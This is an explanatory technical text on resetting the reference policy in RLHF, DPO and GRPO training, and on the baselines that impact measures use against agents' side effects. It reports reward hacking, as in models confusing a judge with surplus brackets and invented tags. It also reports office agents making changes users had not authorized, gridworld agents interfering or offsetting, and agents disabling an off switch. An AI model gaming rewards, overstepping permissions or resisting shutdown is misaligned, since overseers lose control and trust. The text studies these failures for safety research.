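Yuan and colleagues change only the reference margin. They set it to zero when the reference prefers the rejected answer and otherwise leave it unchanged. In the example, this raises the weight at a policy margin of −5 from 0.18 to 0.62, and the weight stays above 0.5 until the policy itself prefers the good answer. In the same comparison, agreement rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, their full method beat standard DPO with Llama 3 models by 8.9 percentage points, averaged over raw and length-adjusted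 win rates. Nearly half of that gain came from other changes, including a better reference model.

The correction assumes that the labels are right. If the reference prefers the "rejected" answer because that answer is good, setting its margin to zero reinforces the labeling error, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Yamamoto and Kawahara found many such pairs when they taught a model new facts. They used the model's own answers as the rejected ones, and about two-thirds of those were factually correct. Standard DPO trained the model against them along with the rest, and accuracy did not improve. On pairs like these, the reference's preference is more accurate than the label, so the weaker training signal that looks like premature satisfaction usefully limits how much the model learns from the error.

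## Resetting the reference policy during training

A frozen reference policy becomes more restrictive as training succeeds, because the penalty for moving away from it grows even when the developers wanted the change. Many developers therefore replace the reference during training with a recent copy of the model. This lets training continue, but the penalty no longer measures how far the model has moved from a policy that someone had reason to trust.

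### Hard resets, moving averages and no penalty

A hard reset replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current model at chosen points in training. The KL divergence between them drops to zero, and the penalty then measures divergence from the new reference. The model is no longer penalized for what it learned before the reset, so if some of that was bad, the reset is a renormalization.

A moving average resets the reference gradually. After each step, the reference takes on a small share τ of the current model's parameters and keeps the rest of its own. With τ = 1%, half of the original is gone after 69 steps and more than 99% after 500. The penalty depends only on the distance between the model and this trailing reference. For example, if the policy is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and its mean moves by 0.002 per step in a constant direction, the reference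 trails it by about 0.2. The divergence between them stays at about 0.02 nats as long as the movement continues. After 2,000 steps, the policy is 8 nats from where it began, but the penalty is still computed on 0.02.

Some methods use a moving average to pull the model back towards its initial policy, whereas resetting the reference lets it move further away. In Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, the developer periodically replaces the model with an average of its own recent parameters and restarts the average from the initial policy.

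Dropping the KL penalty is the limiting case of frequent resets. If a developer reset the reference after every gradient step, the two policies would be identical at the start of each step. KL divergence is at its minimum there, so the penalty would contribute nothing to the gradient, whatever its coefficient.

### What developers have done

An early version for language models was trust-region DPO, by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which copies the current policy into the reference after a set number of updates. In the earlier DPO example, the reference had a margin of −20 nats, the policy had improved to −5, and the pair's weight in training had fallen from 0.5 to 0.18. After a reset, both margins are −5 and the weight returns to 0.5, so the pair regains its influence on training. This helps if the policy still gives the bad answer too often, but does harm if the label was wrong.

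Gorbatovski and colleagues also argued that updating the reference counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one.

DeepSeek reset the reference policy on a regular schedule when training its reasoning models, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several replies to each prompt and rewards each one for beating the group's average. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, dividing the run into 26 rounds. DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model, went through two stages of reinforcement learning. The first used the same interval and coefficient. For the second, which lasted 1,700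 steps, *DeepSeek-R1* says only that most of the earlier settings were kept, so it is unclear whether the resets continued.

DeepSeek had some other protection against reward hacking. Its rewards for reasoning came from rules, such as whether a final answer was correct or a program passed its tests. The company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large runs. It used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's second stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

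Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, reset the reference by judgement rather than on a fixed schedule, doing so when scores on held-out problems fell sharply or stopped improving. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well and trained it on 136,000 problems with automatically checked answers. Even with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, they observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and slow learning. Compared with the starting model, they report average gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science questions, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the starting model had often put its answers in the wrong tags.

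These gains can't be credited to the resets alone. Each reset also cleared the optimizer's internal state, and between runs the team added data, changed the reward, doubled the number of replies per prompt and lengthened the context. The first run provides the most informative comparison. When the team simply extended it, scores on programming problems dropped suddenly, but after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, they kept improving. Even here, clearing the optimizer state may explain part of the improvement. In the third run, the model began repeating its answers without stopping. A reset alone would have made a model with this habit the new reference. The team addressed the problem by changing the reward to penalize replies that did not end properly.

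Resets can also occur when the code has no KL penalty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, point to the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, whose training fits the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy and a reference to the reward of each reply. The reference is a recent policy, so updating it has the same effect as a reset.

### Why K rounds divide the coefficient by K

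For a fixed reward, we can calculate exactly how much protection the resets remove. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β). Suppose a developer trains to that optimum, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. Writing π₀ for the original policy, and leaving out the constants that make the probabilities add up to one, we get

π₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β)

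π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β) = π₀ × exp(2r/β)

π_K ∝ π₀ × exp(Kr/β) = π₀ × exp(r/(β/K))

The last line is also the solution of a single round that starts from the original policy with coefficient β/K. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* for a training method that repeatedly refreshes its reference.

Suppose the original policy behaves badly in 0.1% of its replies, the reward model overrates those replies by one point, and β is 0.5. Each round then multiplies the odds of a bad reply by e², or about 7.4.

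| Round | Probability of the bad behaviour | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 5.2% | 0.058 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 28.8% | 0.289 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 74.9% | 0.455 | 4.61 |

With a fixed reference and the same coefficient, the behaviour would have stayed at 0.7% however long training went on. A developer who logs only the penalty sees four values that add up to 0.81 nats, even though the model has moved 4.61 nats from the original.

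A lower initial probability delays this only a little, unless it is exactly zero, in which case it stays at zero. A behaviour that starts at one in a million passes 50% in the seventh round, compared with the fourth for one that starts at one in a thousand, because the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the initial probability.

Resets also slow recovery after the developer corrects the reward model. Suppose the correction comes after the fourth round, and the bad behaviour now scores one point less than the alternatives. With a fixed reference, the optimum depends only on the current reward, so the next round would bring the behaviour down to about 0.01%. With resets, the next round only brings it down from 74.9% to 28.8%. The policy reflects the sum of all past rewards, so it takes four corrected rounds to undo four bad ones. For the same reason, K rounds with K different reward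 models equal one round with their average at β/K. If the developer retrains the reward model between rounds and each version makes different mistakes, many of the mistakes will partly cancel, but errors that every version shares will not.

The same arithmetic favours resets when the rare behaviour is a correct solution. Shu and colleagues compare drawing all samples from the original policy with drawing the same number in batches from successively refreshed policies. If every useful reply scores higher than every other reply, the refreshed policies are more likely to produce at least one useful reply. In the example, 400 draws from the original policy have a 33% chance of including the 0.1% behaviour, whereas 100 draws in each of four rounds are almost certain to include it. The proof assumes exact updates, which raise the probability of high-scoring replies even if they have never been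 sampled. A real run that draws 100 replies in its first round has about a 90% chance of missing a 0.1% solution, and if it does, it has no correct reply to reinforce. The formula also gives the same result for a rare exploit as for a rare solution with the same reward.

Real training also stops short of the optimum that the calculation assumes. At DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, a one-point advantage would multiply a reply's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰ in a single round, so the optimal model would give the highest-scoring reply practically every time, and no model gets there in 400 steps. With such a small coefficient, the number and size of the training steps limit the movement much more than the penalty does. Replacing the reference gives up less protection than the factor K suggests, because the penalty provided little to begin with.

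### How a fixed reference can lose the best replies

So far, the argument for resets has been that the penalty hinders training in practice. Huang and colleagues add a theoretical argument that training with a fixed reference can go wrong before it reaches the optimum.

They measure a policy's coverage by the average number of replies one has to draw to get an optimal one, so a lower number is better. Even when a pretrained model has good coverage, giving the best answer once in six tries, the standard reinforcement learning method can at first make that answer rarer.

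Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. The best scores 1 and has probability 1/6, a decent one scores 0.9 and has probability 2/3, and a useless one scores 0 and has probability 1/6. The average reward is 0.77. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO descend, changes each reply's logit (the number the model turns into a probability) in proportion to the reply's probability times its advantage over the average. This product is 1/6 × 0.23, or 0.039, for the best reply and 2/3 × 0.13, or 0.089, for the decent one. The decent reply's logit rises more than twice as fast because the model gives that reply four times as often. Most of the decent reply's added probability comes from the useless reply, but a little comes from the best one, which becomes rarer even as the average reward rises.

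The loss in this example is slight and later reverses, but Huang and colleagues construct a case where it is much larger. The initial policy gives an optimal reply at least once in six tries on average, and the algorithm has exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. To come within ε of the maximum reward, training still has to pass through a stage where the number of draws needed for an optimal reply is exponential in 1/√ε. Cutting ε to a quarter roughly squares that number. They call this coverage collapse. During the collapse, the gradient almost vanishes and reward barely improves for an exponentially long time. Best-of-n sampling from the initial policy would have found an optimal reply in a few draws.

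A KL penalty towards the initial policy does not prevent the collapse. Its coefficient can't be much larger than ε if the policy is to reach a reward within ε of the maximum, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the best reply's probability is almost zero. A strong penalty would keep the best reply available but hold the policy near its starting point.

Resets avoid this choice. Each round can use a strong penalty, which makes it an easy problem with a solution close by, and the rounds add up. If C is the initial number of draws and each round comes close enough to its exact solution, the final policy falls short of the maximum reward by at most

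β × ln(2C) / K

With C = 6 and β = 0.5, the shortfall after 25 rounds is guaranteed to be at most 0.05. The theorem also implies that on most prompts (at least 76% for 25 rounds), every policy along the way gives an optimal reply at least half as often as the original policy did.

However, the guarantee in this example requires each round to end within about a millionth of a nat of its exact solution. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per round, and they recommend solving each round more thoroughly. Their full guarantees for specific algorithms also assume a simplified model that learns only a set of weights on fixed features, with a reward that is linear in the same features. The collapse is a worst case built for the proof. They expect it to occur in real language models, but we can't infer from the theorem how often.

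The main limitation for alignment is that the theorem defines "optimal" by the reward used in training, which may differ from what the designers want. If the highest-scoring reply is an exploit, the theorem guarantees that training with resets will keep the exploit available and converge on it. A fixed reference that let the exploit disappear would help the designers, though only by luck. The result is therefore a strong reason to reset when the reward can be trusted, but it gives no reason to think that resetting makes a bad reward safer.

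A reward can be unreliable even when a program computes it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training small models on such rewards, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Whether resets keep the reward model accurate

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* deals with wrong rewards. In it, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared resetting the reference policy with keeping it fixed. They trained four small models to summarize Reddit posts. As in the overoptimization experiments, a larger "gold" reward model labelled the training preferences and scored the results. They reset the reference policy every 200 steps and tuned the KL coefficient separately for training with and without resets. The table gives the share of summaries that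 the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | DPO | Trust-region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resetting the reference policy gained between 8 and 16 points for three of the four models and nothing for the fourth. With DPO, resetting it made little difference.

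Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better than weakening the penalty towards the original policy. They compared a run with β = 0.3 and resets to one with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference. By the β/K formula, the two should have about the same optimum after five resets. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the gold score was much higher with resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in the i-th round, so that the two methods had the same optimum in every round. This did better than a constant coefficient but worse than resets.

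The formula correctly describes where training would end up if every round ran to its optimum. These runs stopped earlier, so their results also depended on the path training took. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the sharpness of the reward peaks that training climbs. A reward model may give a very high score to one odd phrasing and a low score to nearly the same reply worded differently. Real quality seldom changes that abruptly, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error.

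They state this as an inequality. Suppose the true rewards of two very similar replies never differ by more than 0.1, but the reward model separates some such pairs by more than 2 points. If those pairs make up a share s of the policy's replies, the reward model's average prediction error exceeds the lowest possible value by at least 0.25 × s nats. A policy that stays away from steep peaks therefore avoids one source of error in the reward model.

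In the reset runs, the gradient was large at the start of each round, while reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the policy settled into a flatter region, where the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences better. The next round started from that region, with a penalty for leaving it. This would also explain why weakening the penalty for moving away from the original policy did not help as much as resetting, since a weaker penalty doesn't hold the policy near the region the previous round found. In runs of 1,500 steps each, longer rounds, and so fewer resets, gave a better gold score for the same KL divergence from the original policy, though rounds of 400 steps took too much computing to be practical. A developer who resets as soon as the reward stops rising would miss most of the benefit.

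The result did not carry over well to AlpacaFarm, a broader task made up of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preferences and the final verdicts, and the win rates were as follows:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
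| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets beat the fixed reference only for the smallest model, and by half a point. Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure twice more for the middle model, training a new reward model each time. Resets lost to the fixed reference in two of the three runs (22.3% against 25.1%, and 27.1% against 27.6%). They won clearly in the third (42.4% against 38.5%), which had the most accurate reward model. This pattern fits the simpler view that resets let the policy move further from its starting point, which helps when the reward model is good. If resets mainly protected against errors in the reward model, one would expect them to help most when it is weak, and these few runs suggest the opposite.

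The last row of the table belongs to a method that dispenses with the reference. Gradient regularization subtracts the squared size of the gradient from the training objective:

maximize: average reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

The gradient is large on a steep slope, so the penalty directly pushes training towards flat regions. To estimate it, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again and takes the difference. This extra step takes little time compared with generating the replies. In one setting on a mathematics task, it increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generation took 7.4 seconds.

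Gradient regularization uses no reference policy, so there is no reference to drift or absorb bad behaviour. But it protects only against errors that form steep peaks in the reward. A reward model that overrates flattery in any wording has a broad, flat maximum, which gradient regularization could favour. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not observe it in their experiments. Their theory also concerns continuous actions with a measurable distance between them, and there is no agreed measure of distance between two replies.

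### Training without a KL penalty

Several developers of large reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without it, and Kimi K2 among those that kept it. The usual argument for dropping it is that long reasoning has to differ greatly from what the initial model writes, and that the policy has little to exploit when a program checks the answer.

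*Scaling Up RL* accepts the argument against the KL penalty for models that come straight from pretraining. But the NVIDIA team found a small penalty useful for a model that already reasons coherently, because it slowed the policy's collapse into a few kinds of reply. GRPO learns from differences among replies to the same prompt, so it learns nothing once the replies are all alike.

How much the penalty matters depends heavily on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, first with a rule that checked the answer and then with a small language model as judge. The judge saw the correct solution and only had to score answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems solved.

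| Reward | Model | Before RL | No penalty | Fixed KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty slowed the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability when it trained without a penalty. In unpenalized runs, the models learned to confuse the judge with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL coefficient was a cautious value carried over from other experiments, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap with gradient regularization, but it is unlikely to change the contrast between 1.9% and 55.5%.

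Resetting the reference policy often is close to training without a penalty, so this comparison applies to frequent resets too. A developer loses little by resetting often if the reward comes from a reliable check. If it comes from a learned judge, limiting the distance from the original policy may be the only thing that keeps the policy from exploiting the judge's mistakes, and each reset loosens that limit.

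### Keeping the original reference as well

A developer does not have to choose between the original reference and a recent one. The penalty can include both, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the original:

maximize: average advantage − β × [α × KL(policy ‖ original) + (1 − α) × KL(policy ‖ recent)]

The advantage A is the reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. Subtracting that average doesn't affect the odds between replies, so A can stand in for r in the earlier formulas. The solution has the same form as before, with a weighted geometric mean of the two policies in place of the single reference:

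π_(t+1) ∝ π₀^α × π_t^(1−α) × exp(A/β)

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary resets, and α = 1 gives a fixed reference. In between, each round keeps only the fraction 1 − α of what earlier rounds added to the logarithm of the odds. With a constant advantage, the total after many rounds is

(A/β) × (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …) = A/(αβ)

The series has a finite sum, so the policy stops moving. It settles at the same point as it would with a single fixed reference and the coefficient αβ, as if resets had stopped after 1/α rounds. In the example where the bad behaviour starts at 0.1%, with β = 0.5 and an advantage of one point, the probabilities change as follows.

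| Round | Resets only (α = 0) | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 74.9% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 57.3% | 5.1% |
| Limit | 100% | 74.9% | 5.2% |

The recent reference is still useful here because the double penalty spreads the change over many rounds, each with fresh samples and a target close to the current policy. A fixed reference with the coefficient αβ would allow the whole change at once. Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to small, strongly penalized steps like these. A large β with a small α would keep such steps while limiting the total change, though their proofs cover only penalties towards the most recent policy.

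The original term also preserves traits that don't affect the reward. If training were exact, resets would leave these traits unchanged, because replies with equal rewards would keep their relative odds. Real training makes small errors in every round, and resets alone don't correct them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, came to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, which a check on the final answer doesn't penalize. The resets may not have caused this, since its base model had learned both languages and the KL coefficient was tiny. Suppose, though, that a model keeps to one language in 99% of its replies, and each round happens to reduce the log-odds of doing so by 0.2. After 26 rounds with resets alone, the share falls to 35%. With α = 0.25, it levels off at about 98%. DeepSeek solved the problem for R1 by adding a reward for staying in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.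 Somebody has to notice a trait before adding a reward for it, whereas the penalty towards the original also applies to unnoticed traits.

However, α limits good changes as well as bad ones. A correct solution that starts at 0.1% with the same advantage also stops at 5.2% when α is 0.5, and the original term pulls every later version of the policy back towards the original's faults. The limit A/(αβ) also grows with the advantage, so a very large reward-model error can still outweigh both references.

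Both penalties are also computed only on the training prompts, so a model that trains on mathematics can change how it answers medical questions without increasing either one. Some developers use additional data to cover part of this gap. As Ackermann and colleagues recount, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to RLHF in 2022 that kept training the model to predict ordinary pretraining text, so that it would not lose abilities the reward did not measure. The pretraining text stays the same throughout the run, however often the developer resets the reference policy.

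## Three baselines for measuring an agent's side effects

Impact measures quantify the damage an agent does as a difference from a baseline state. A KL penalty measures how unusual the agent's actions are, so it can be small even when an ordinary action does a lot of damage.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with two tasks. In the first, a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, but the robot can walk around it. In the second, the robot has to make an omelette, which it can't do without breaking eggs. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in a house that a robot should leave alone. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a general penalty, β × d(actual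 state; baseline state), from the task reward r.

If taking the detour around the vase loses the robot 2 points, the omelette is worth 50, and β × d is 10 for breaking either the vase or the eggs, the robot walks around the vase but still breaks the eggs.

Language-model agents have side effects too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the agent changed or sent something the user had not authorized. The share was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, and 4.1% among those runs when ambiguous requests were excluded. On ambiguous requests, the agent should have asked a question, but the goal counted as met whatever it did. This benchmark compares each run with a list of permitted changes, while impact measures are for situations where nobody has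 written such a list.

### The definitions and a timeline

Two of the three common baselines need a "no-op", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began, at every time t.
- The inaction baseline at time t is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline at time t is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did until time t − 1 and then done nothing instead of its last action.

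Suppose a vase stands on the first square of a conveyor belt, which moves it forward one square per step and drops it at the third step. The robot lifts the vase off with its first action and then does nothing.

| Time | Actual state | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | square 1 | square 1 | square 1 | – |
| 1 | off the belt | square 1 | square 2 | square 2 |
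| 2 | off the belt | square 1 | square 3 | off the belt |
| 3 | off the belt | square 1 | broken | off the belt |
| 4 | off the belt | square 1 | broken | off the belt |

At time 1 the two inaction baselines agree, because there is only one action to leave out. At time 2 the robot's last action was to wait, so leaving it out makes the stepwise baseline the same as the actual state.

The starting-state baseline is fixed, like a frozen reference policy. The inaction baseline changes as the world changes, but the agent's actions can't affect it. The stepwise baseline includes the effects of all the agent's actions except the last, much as if a developer reset the reference after every step.

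*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and described the assumption behind each choice. Using the starting state assumes that the world is already arranged as people want it. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange things well. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the agent. If a robot moves a chair and someone sits down in it, the stepwise baseline soon includes a person in that chair, while the inaction baseline still has an empty chair in the old place.

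All three baselines are meant to measure an agent's impact, not to judge its performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this point about research on side effects. In Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, by contrast, the reference policy's true reward is the threshold for failure.

### Interference

The starting-state baseline fails when the world changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it at the end. The robot only has to reach a goal square. It can get there without touching the dish, or by stepping into the dish's square and pushing it off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

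The dish exists in the starting state. Once the customer eats it, the robot can't bring it back, so any measure that counts lost options gives a higher d from then on. The robot can keep d lower by taking the dish away from the customer. This is interference, in which the agent stops a change it did not cause because the change would count against it. In both inaction baselines, the customer also eats the dish, so saving it doesn't lower d.

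*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later turned this into a formal test. The test removes the task reward, so the agent earns only the reward meant to prevent side effects. If any policy then scores higher than the default policy (doing nothing, for example), the agent has an incentive to interfere, since it has no task that would justify departing from the default.

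"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" proposes rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. On its own, this reward encourages interference, because the agent might keep the sushi from the customer in case a future task needs it. The paper therefore adds a hypothetical second agent, which starts from the state that would have resulted if the real agent had done nothing. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the second agent could also complete it. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, saving it earns no credit. The paper proves that in deterministic environments, no policy then earns more of this reward than doing nothing.

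Another test of the method used a restaurant where interfering required a longer route to the goal. The agent still took the dish in every episode without a baseline, but never did with one. In a version that estimated the rewards with a small neural network, the baseline reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

### Offsetting

The inaction baseline creates a different bad incentive for offsetting, where the agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline. In the timeline, the vase breaks at time 3 if the robot does nothing. If the robot rescues the vase, the world then differs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays whole.

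Suppose the rescue earns 50 points once, the episode lasts 20 steps, and the robot loses 2 points for every step at which the vase's state differs from its baseline state. If the robot puts the vase back on the first square at time 2, the vase breaks at time 5, and from then on its state matches the inaction baseline again.

| Behaviour | Total with inaction baseline | Total with stepwise baseline |
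|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue it and wait | 50 − 40 = 10 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Rescue it, then put it back | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

With the inaction baseline, the best plan is to collect the reward and then destroy the vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue once, at the step where the robot earns the reward. After that the rescued vase is part of the baseline, and putting it back would incur a second penalty.

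Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the problem to how designers write rewards. Designers usually reward the moment of success, such as lifting the vase, and leave out the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as the vase staying whole. The penalty then treats those consequences like any other side effect. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that people may make decisions that depend on the change before the agent offsets it, so offsetting could do more harm the longer the agent waits.

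The stepwise baseline is also easier to compute during training. Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) notes in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, whereas the inaction baseline also requires the number of steps since the start.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline incorporates harmful changes after one step, just as it does good ones. Suppose the robot puts an intact vase on the belt. The penalty for that step is small because the vase is still whole, as it is in the baseline, where it remains on the table. The next comparison starts with the vase already on the belt. When the vase breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, so d is zero and the harm has been renormalized within a few steps.

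Inaction rollouts address this by predicting, before the baseline moves, what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given state onwards. The method compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and stays on the table in the second, so putting the vase on the belt incurs the penalty for breaking it.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and give the difference k steps ahead the weight

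(1 − γ) × γᵏ

where γ is a discount factor just below one. With γ = 0.99, a permanent breakage two steps ahead gets 98% of the penalty for an immediate one. A breakage 100 steps ahead gets 37%, and one 500 steps ahead gets less than 1%, so even this version largely ignores harm that takes long enough to arrive.

Rollouts also need a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one. Even with a perfect model, an agent that has already been penalized for a predicted harm has no further reason to prevent it. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues later recommended a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start.

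### Faults of the deviation measure

So far, d has been a simple count of differences. Krakovna and colleagues tested three more general measures, and these measures cause some failures that seem to come from the baseline.

The unreachability penalty is 1 − γᴺ, where N is the fewest steps the agent needs to return to the baseline state. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 0.02 if the baseline is two steps away, and reaches its maximum of 1 if the agent can never return. Breaking one vase already makes the baseline unreachable, so breaking a hundred gets the same penalty.

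Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all possible states. A room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four possible states. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four, because it can always break things. With one broken, it can reach only two, and the penalty compared with the intact room is 0.5. With both broken, it can reach only one, and the penalty rises to 0.75, so this measure penalizes breaking the second vase too.

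Attainable utility uses a set of reward functions instead of states. For each function, it takes the absolute difference between the most reward the agent could earn from the actual state and the most it could earn from the baseline state. It then averages these differences. Relative reachability normally counts only decreases, but either measure can use decreases or absolute differences.

A third environment shows why the size of an effect matters. A box blocks the robot's way. The robot can push it into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the side, where it can still be moved. Neither push is fully reversible, because pushing the box back leaves the robot on the other side of it. Unreachability is therefore 1 in both cases, whichever baseline is used, so the robot takes the shorter path and traps the box.

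The measure can also hide a fault of the baseline. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work, describes the measure as a filter for the properties of the baseline. For instance, undiscounted unreachability depends only on whether the agent can get back at all. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty, and the agent has nothing to offset, even with the inaction baseline.

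### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. Their agent learned by tabular Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that stores an estimated value for every action in every state. In each run, the agent explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then did not explore at all for another 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

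The performance score, which the agent never saw, measured whether it had done the task safely, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe one. For each penalty and environment, β was set to whichever of eight values between 0.1 and 300 gave the best score. In the table, UR stands for unreachability, RR for relative reachability and AU for attainable utility.

| Environment | Score without a penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
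|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | 0.8 | RR and AU fail, UR passes | all pass | all pass |
| Vase belt (offsetting) | 0.98 | all pass | 5 of 8 variants fail, 1 is erratic | all pass |
| Box (size of effect) | 0 | RR and AU pass, UR fails | RR and AU pass, UR fails | RR and AU pass, UR fails |

In the first two environments, an agent with no penalty did well, and adding a penalty meant to prevent side effects made it behave worse when the baseline was wrong. With the starting-state baseline, RR and AU lowered the sushi score from 0.8 to 0.

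Unreachability passed the sushi test only because its penalty never varied. The belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is never reachable again and the penalty is always 1. This gives the agent no reason to touch the dish or to avoid touching it, so the pass doesn't count in unreachability's favor.

The experiments show the direction of each incentive more reliably than its strength. In the sushi restaurant both routes were equally long, and in the vase environment the agent lost no reward by moving, so even a very small penalty could decide the agent's behavior. The 2020 experiment is better evidence that agents will interfere even when that means taking a longer route. β was chosen using the hidden score, which a developer wouldn't have because it is what the designer failed to write down. Exact relative reachability also requires the reachability between every pair of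 states, which is 100 million pairs even in a very small world of 10,000 states.

### The off switch

Krakovna and colleagues also tested whether agents would let people shut them down, using an environment that Turner and colleagues designed. The episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables an off switch.

With the inaction baseline, relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility (AU) agents disabled the off switch when the penalty counted only decreases in what they could do, but left it alone when the penalty counted absolute differences. In the baseline, the agent is shut down and can do nothing more, so disabling the switch increases what it can do, and a penalty on decreases doesn't apply. However, penalizing increases as well also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

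With the starting-state baseline, every variant left the switch alone, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to the irreversibility of disabling it. They could not test the stepwise baseline because their method of computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment, and this environment was not deterministic. They referred readers to Turner and colleagues for the stepwise result.

### Attainable utility preservation

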